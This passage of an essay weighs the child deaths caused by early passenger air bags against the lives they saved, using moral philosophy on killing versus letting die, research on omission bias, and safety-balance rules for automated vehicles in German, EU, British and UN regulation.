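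Deaths peaked at 52 in 1997 and fell to one in 2008. Moving children to the back seat probably accounts for much of this. In crash data from three states, the share of children under four who rode in front fell from 26% in 1995 to 8% in 2001, and NHTSA reports that air bag deaths in this age group fell by about two-thirds. Among children aged eight to 12, the share fell only from 39% to 35%, and deaths fell only a little. (These must be falls in the death rate per vehicle, because the number of children killed rose from eight to 16 over those years as air bags spread.)

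Weaker bags seem to have helped too. From September 1998 to August 2007, passenger bags killed 19 children in cars from the 1997 model year and seven in cars from the 1998 model year, when the redesign began, although there were slightly more 1998 cars. Families drove both model years in the same period, so changes in where children sat can't easily explain the difference. *Front Air Bag Nondeployments in Frontal Crashes* adds that the redesign doesn't appear to have reduced protection for adults.

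By the end of 2008, NHTSA had not confirmed that an air bag meeting the 2000 rule had killed any child in a minor or moderate crash. NHTSA estimated that air bags still saved 2,790 lives in 2017.

### Does a favourable total justify the deaths?

Someone who counts only expected harm, as in the break-even formula, would say yes, because an adult who dies for lack of an air bag loses as much as anyone the bag kills.

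The philosopher Philippa Foot argued in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) that the duty not to injure people is stronger than the duty to help them. In one of her examples, a hospital could save five patients by making a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom the staff cannot move. Foot thought it would be wrong to make the gas, even though nobody wants that patient to die. Warren Quinn (1989) later defended a similar view, arguing that people's bodies belong to them, so others may not override their say over their bodies merely because it would help more people.

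The early passenger airbag resembled the gas in that it killed children as a side effect of protecting adults. It differed in that parents could move a child to the back seat, and regulators could not know which child would die.

Foot gave a different answer about the driver of a runaway tram who must choose between a track with five people on it and a track with one. She argued that the driver will kill someone either way, so he should kill as few as possible. A carmaker might say that it is in the same position, because its cars kill people with or without air bags. That argument is fair when faulty brakes cause the crash, but when the motorist's mistake causes it, a carmaker that leaves out the air bag is closer to someone who fails to help.

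Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) changed the tram case so that a bystander can turn the tram away from five people and towards one. Many people think the bystander may do this, although it means killing one person instead of letting five die. So someone can believe that killing is worse than letting die and still accept that a large enough benefit can justify killing.

One way to apply this moderate view is to give each death the function causes the same weight as several deaths it fails to prevent. If a caused death counts double, the passenger bag passes even on the 1996 figures, which show roughly four people saved for each one killed. If a caused death counts ten times, the passenger bag fails on those figures but passes on the totals up to 2008. The driver's bag passes in every case. But philosophers have no agreed way to choose the multiplier.

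#### Each person's own risk

Another approach is to check whether the function lowers each affected person's risk. Johann Frick defends a version of this in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), arguing that a policy can be justifiable to everyone if it improves each person's prospects beforehand, even though it is certain to harm a few.

Most drivers could accept the driver's bag on these terms, but nobody could have justified the passenger bag this way to a baby in the front seat, because it raised the baby's risk. The protection that babies would later get from air bags as adults does not answer this objection, because the children who died never received it. The adults of the early 1990s were protected without having faced the danger as babies, since they had grown up before passenger bags were common.

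Consent can sometimes justify a higher risk, but babies can't consent, and most parents knew too little to consent for them. In a 1996 survey, 78% thought it was safe for a child of eight or under to ride in front of a passenger air bag. By 2002, that share had fallen to 18%.

Putting the child in the back seat is acceptable on all these views because it lowers the child's risk without taking protection away from an adult. The disagreement matters most when no such remedy is available.

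### Reluctance to vaccinate

Psychologists have found that many people weigh harm they cause more heavily than harm they fail to prevent. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine that flu would kill ten in 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. Ritov and Baron asked for the highest vaccine death rate at which people would still vaccinate their own child.

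Most people chose a figure well below ten, and those who were reluctant accepted about five on average. A parent with that limit would refuse a vaccine that killed six in 10,000 and leave the child with a risk of ten in 10,000. People were even more reluctant when told that the vaccine could kill only children in a certain risk group, although the overall risk was the same and no test could identify those children.

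Ritov and Baron called this omission bias. They thought people were distinguishing between acts and omissions in a case where the distinction was irrelevant. If so, the same bias may explain why deaths caused by air bags seem worse than the deaths air bags prevent.

Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb (2003) replied that such studies had not convincingly shown that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate, or that such reluctance would be a bias. Baron and Ritov (2004) answered with new evidence of the preference, but recognised that some people have the opposite one. In a meta-analysis, Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) found a moderate average effect, which was stronger in judgements of blame and morality than in decisions. They also found some signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. The preference is probably real, but it varies between people and situations.

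The vaccine studies don't refute Foot. When parents choose for one child, the same child faces both the disease and the vaccine, so refusing the vaccine when it is less risky than the disease looks like a mistake. The passenger air bag, however, put children at risk to protect adults. A person could stop making the mistake about vaccines and still object to the air bag for that reason.

### A positive balance of risks

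Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a government panel, combined a test of total harm with protection for individuals. It held that the state may license automated driving only if it is expected to bring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission called a positive balance of risks. If a system meets that test, the commission held, technically unavoidable risks are no reason to forbid it.

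The commission also ruled out offsetting victims against one another, and said that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't. It accepted that a manufacturer might program a car to minimise injuries in an unavoidable crash, provided this reduced every road user's risk equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, where nobody knows in advance whom the vaccine will harm. The early passenger bag would fail this condition, because its danger was concentrated on children in front seats.

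The commission wrote that a death from an air bag that inflates improperly "remains a wrong". But it would not hold the manufacturer liable if the company had done everything reasonable to prevent such deaths.

#### What later rules adopted

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares international, European, German and British rules. The table also includes the global rules that a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

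| Rule | Required safety |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | No more risk than a competently and carefully driven car |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No more overall risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable service |
| German ordinance of 2022 | As safe as ordinary traffic in one passage, safer than human drivers in another |
| British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and better road safety overall |
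| UN global rules of 2026 | As good as a competent human driver, or better |

Like the commission, these rules compare automated systems with human drivers, but most allow a system that is only as safe as a human. The British Act comes closest to the commission's test. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the government must write its safety principles with both British requirements in mind.

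The EU test adds together the risks to people inside and outside the vehicle. In a footnote, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours, or 100 per billion hours. Suppose human drivers cause that many, 80 inside the vehicle and 20 outside. An automated vehicle that caused 40 inside and 30 outside would pass with a total of 70, even though it raised the risk to pedestrians and cyclists by half.

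The road safety group PACTS (2024) reported that British ministers planned to include fairness among the safety principles for automated vehicles, so that the vehicles did not make vulnerable road users worse off. The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) lists five themes in the draft published in June 2026. Fairness is not one of them, though one theme covers interaction with other road users. The government plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027.

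### Who has to show that the balance is positive?

Under these rules the manufacturer has to make its case before the vehicle goes into service. In Britain, for example, ministers will use the safety principles to decide whether to authorise a vehicle, according to the government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The burden sensibly falls on the manufacturer, because it has the data and earns the profit, while a pedestrian never agreed to take part.

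But no manufacturer can supply complete proof in advance. By the 3/T bound, a thousand vehicles would have to run ten hours a day for about eight years without a death to show that they meet the EU's suggested limit. The UN rules therefore rely on a safety case, a structured argument from several kinds of evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), written about the draft rules, notes that the draft set no single pass mark. Part of the proof comes after deployment, when manufacturers must monitor and report on their vehicles' performance.

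A manufacturer should also have to show the balance of benefit and harm separately for any group that bears the risk without sharing the benefit. Congress passed the law requiring passenger air bags in 1991, the same year NHTSA first warned parents about child seats, so the danger to babies was known before most of the bags were installed. A separate test for children might have led to the weaker bags or the campaign for rear seating sooner.

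### When to switch a function off

Once a function is in service, the burden of proof can be too heavy on either side. The German ordinance requires the authorities to withdraw a permit if they cannot rule out danger to life and limb. Nolte and colleagues point out that, taken literally, such wording prohibits automated vehicles altogether, because some risk always remains. But if critics first had to prove that a function did net harm, the function might kill many people while they gathered the evidence.

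A better rule is to compare the likely harm during the investigation if the function stays on with the likely harm if it is switched off. Suppose a function saves ten lives a year, but a suspected fault, if real, would make it kill 40 people a year. Switching it off is better if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 25%. For someone who gives deaths the function causes twice the weight of deaths it would have prevented, the threshold is 12.5%. By this rule, keeping MCAS active after the first crash was a poor decision, because switching it off would have given up little protection.

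From 1997 to 2008, air bags killed 222 people and saved roughly 26,600, so switching them all off would have been much worse than leaving them on. But switching off an air bag only when a child sat in front of it could save the child and still protect adults. When a safety function endangers an identifiable group, regulators should consider turning it off for that group first, without waiting for proof that it does more harm than good overall.
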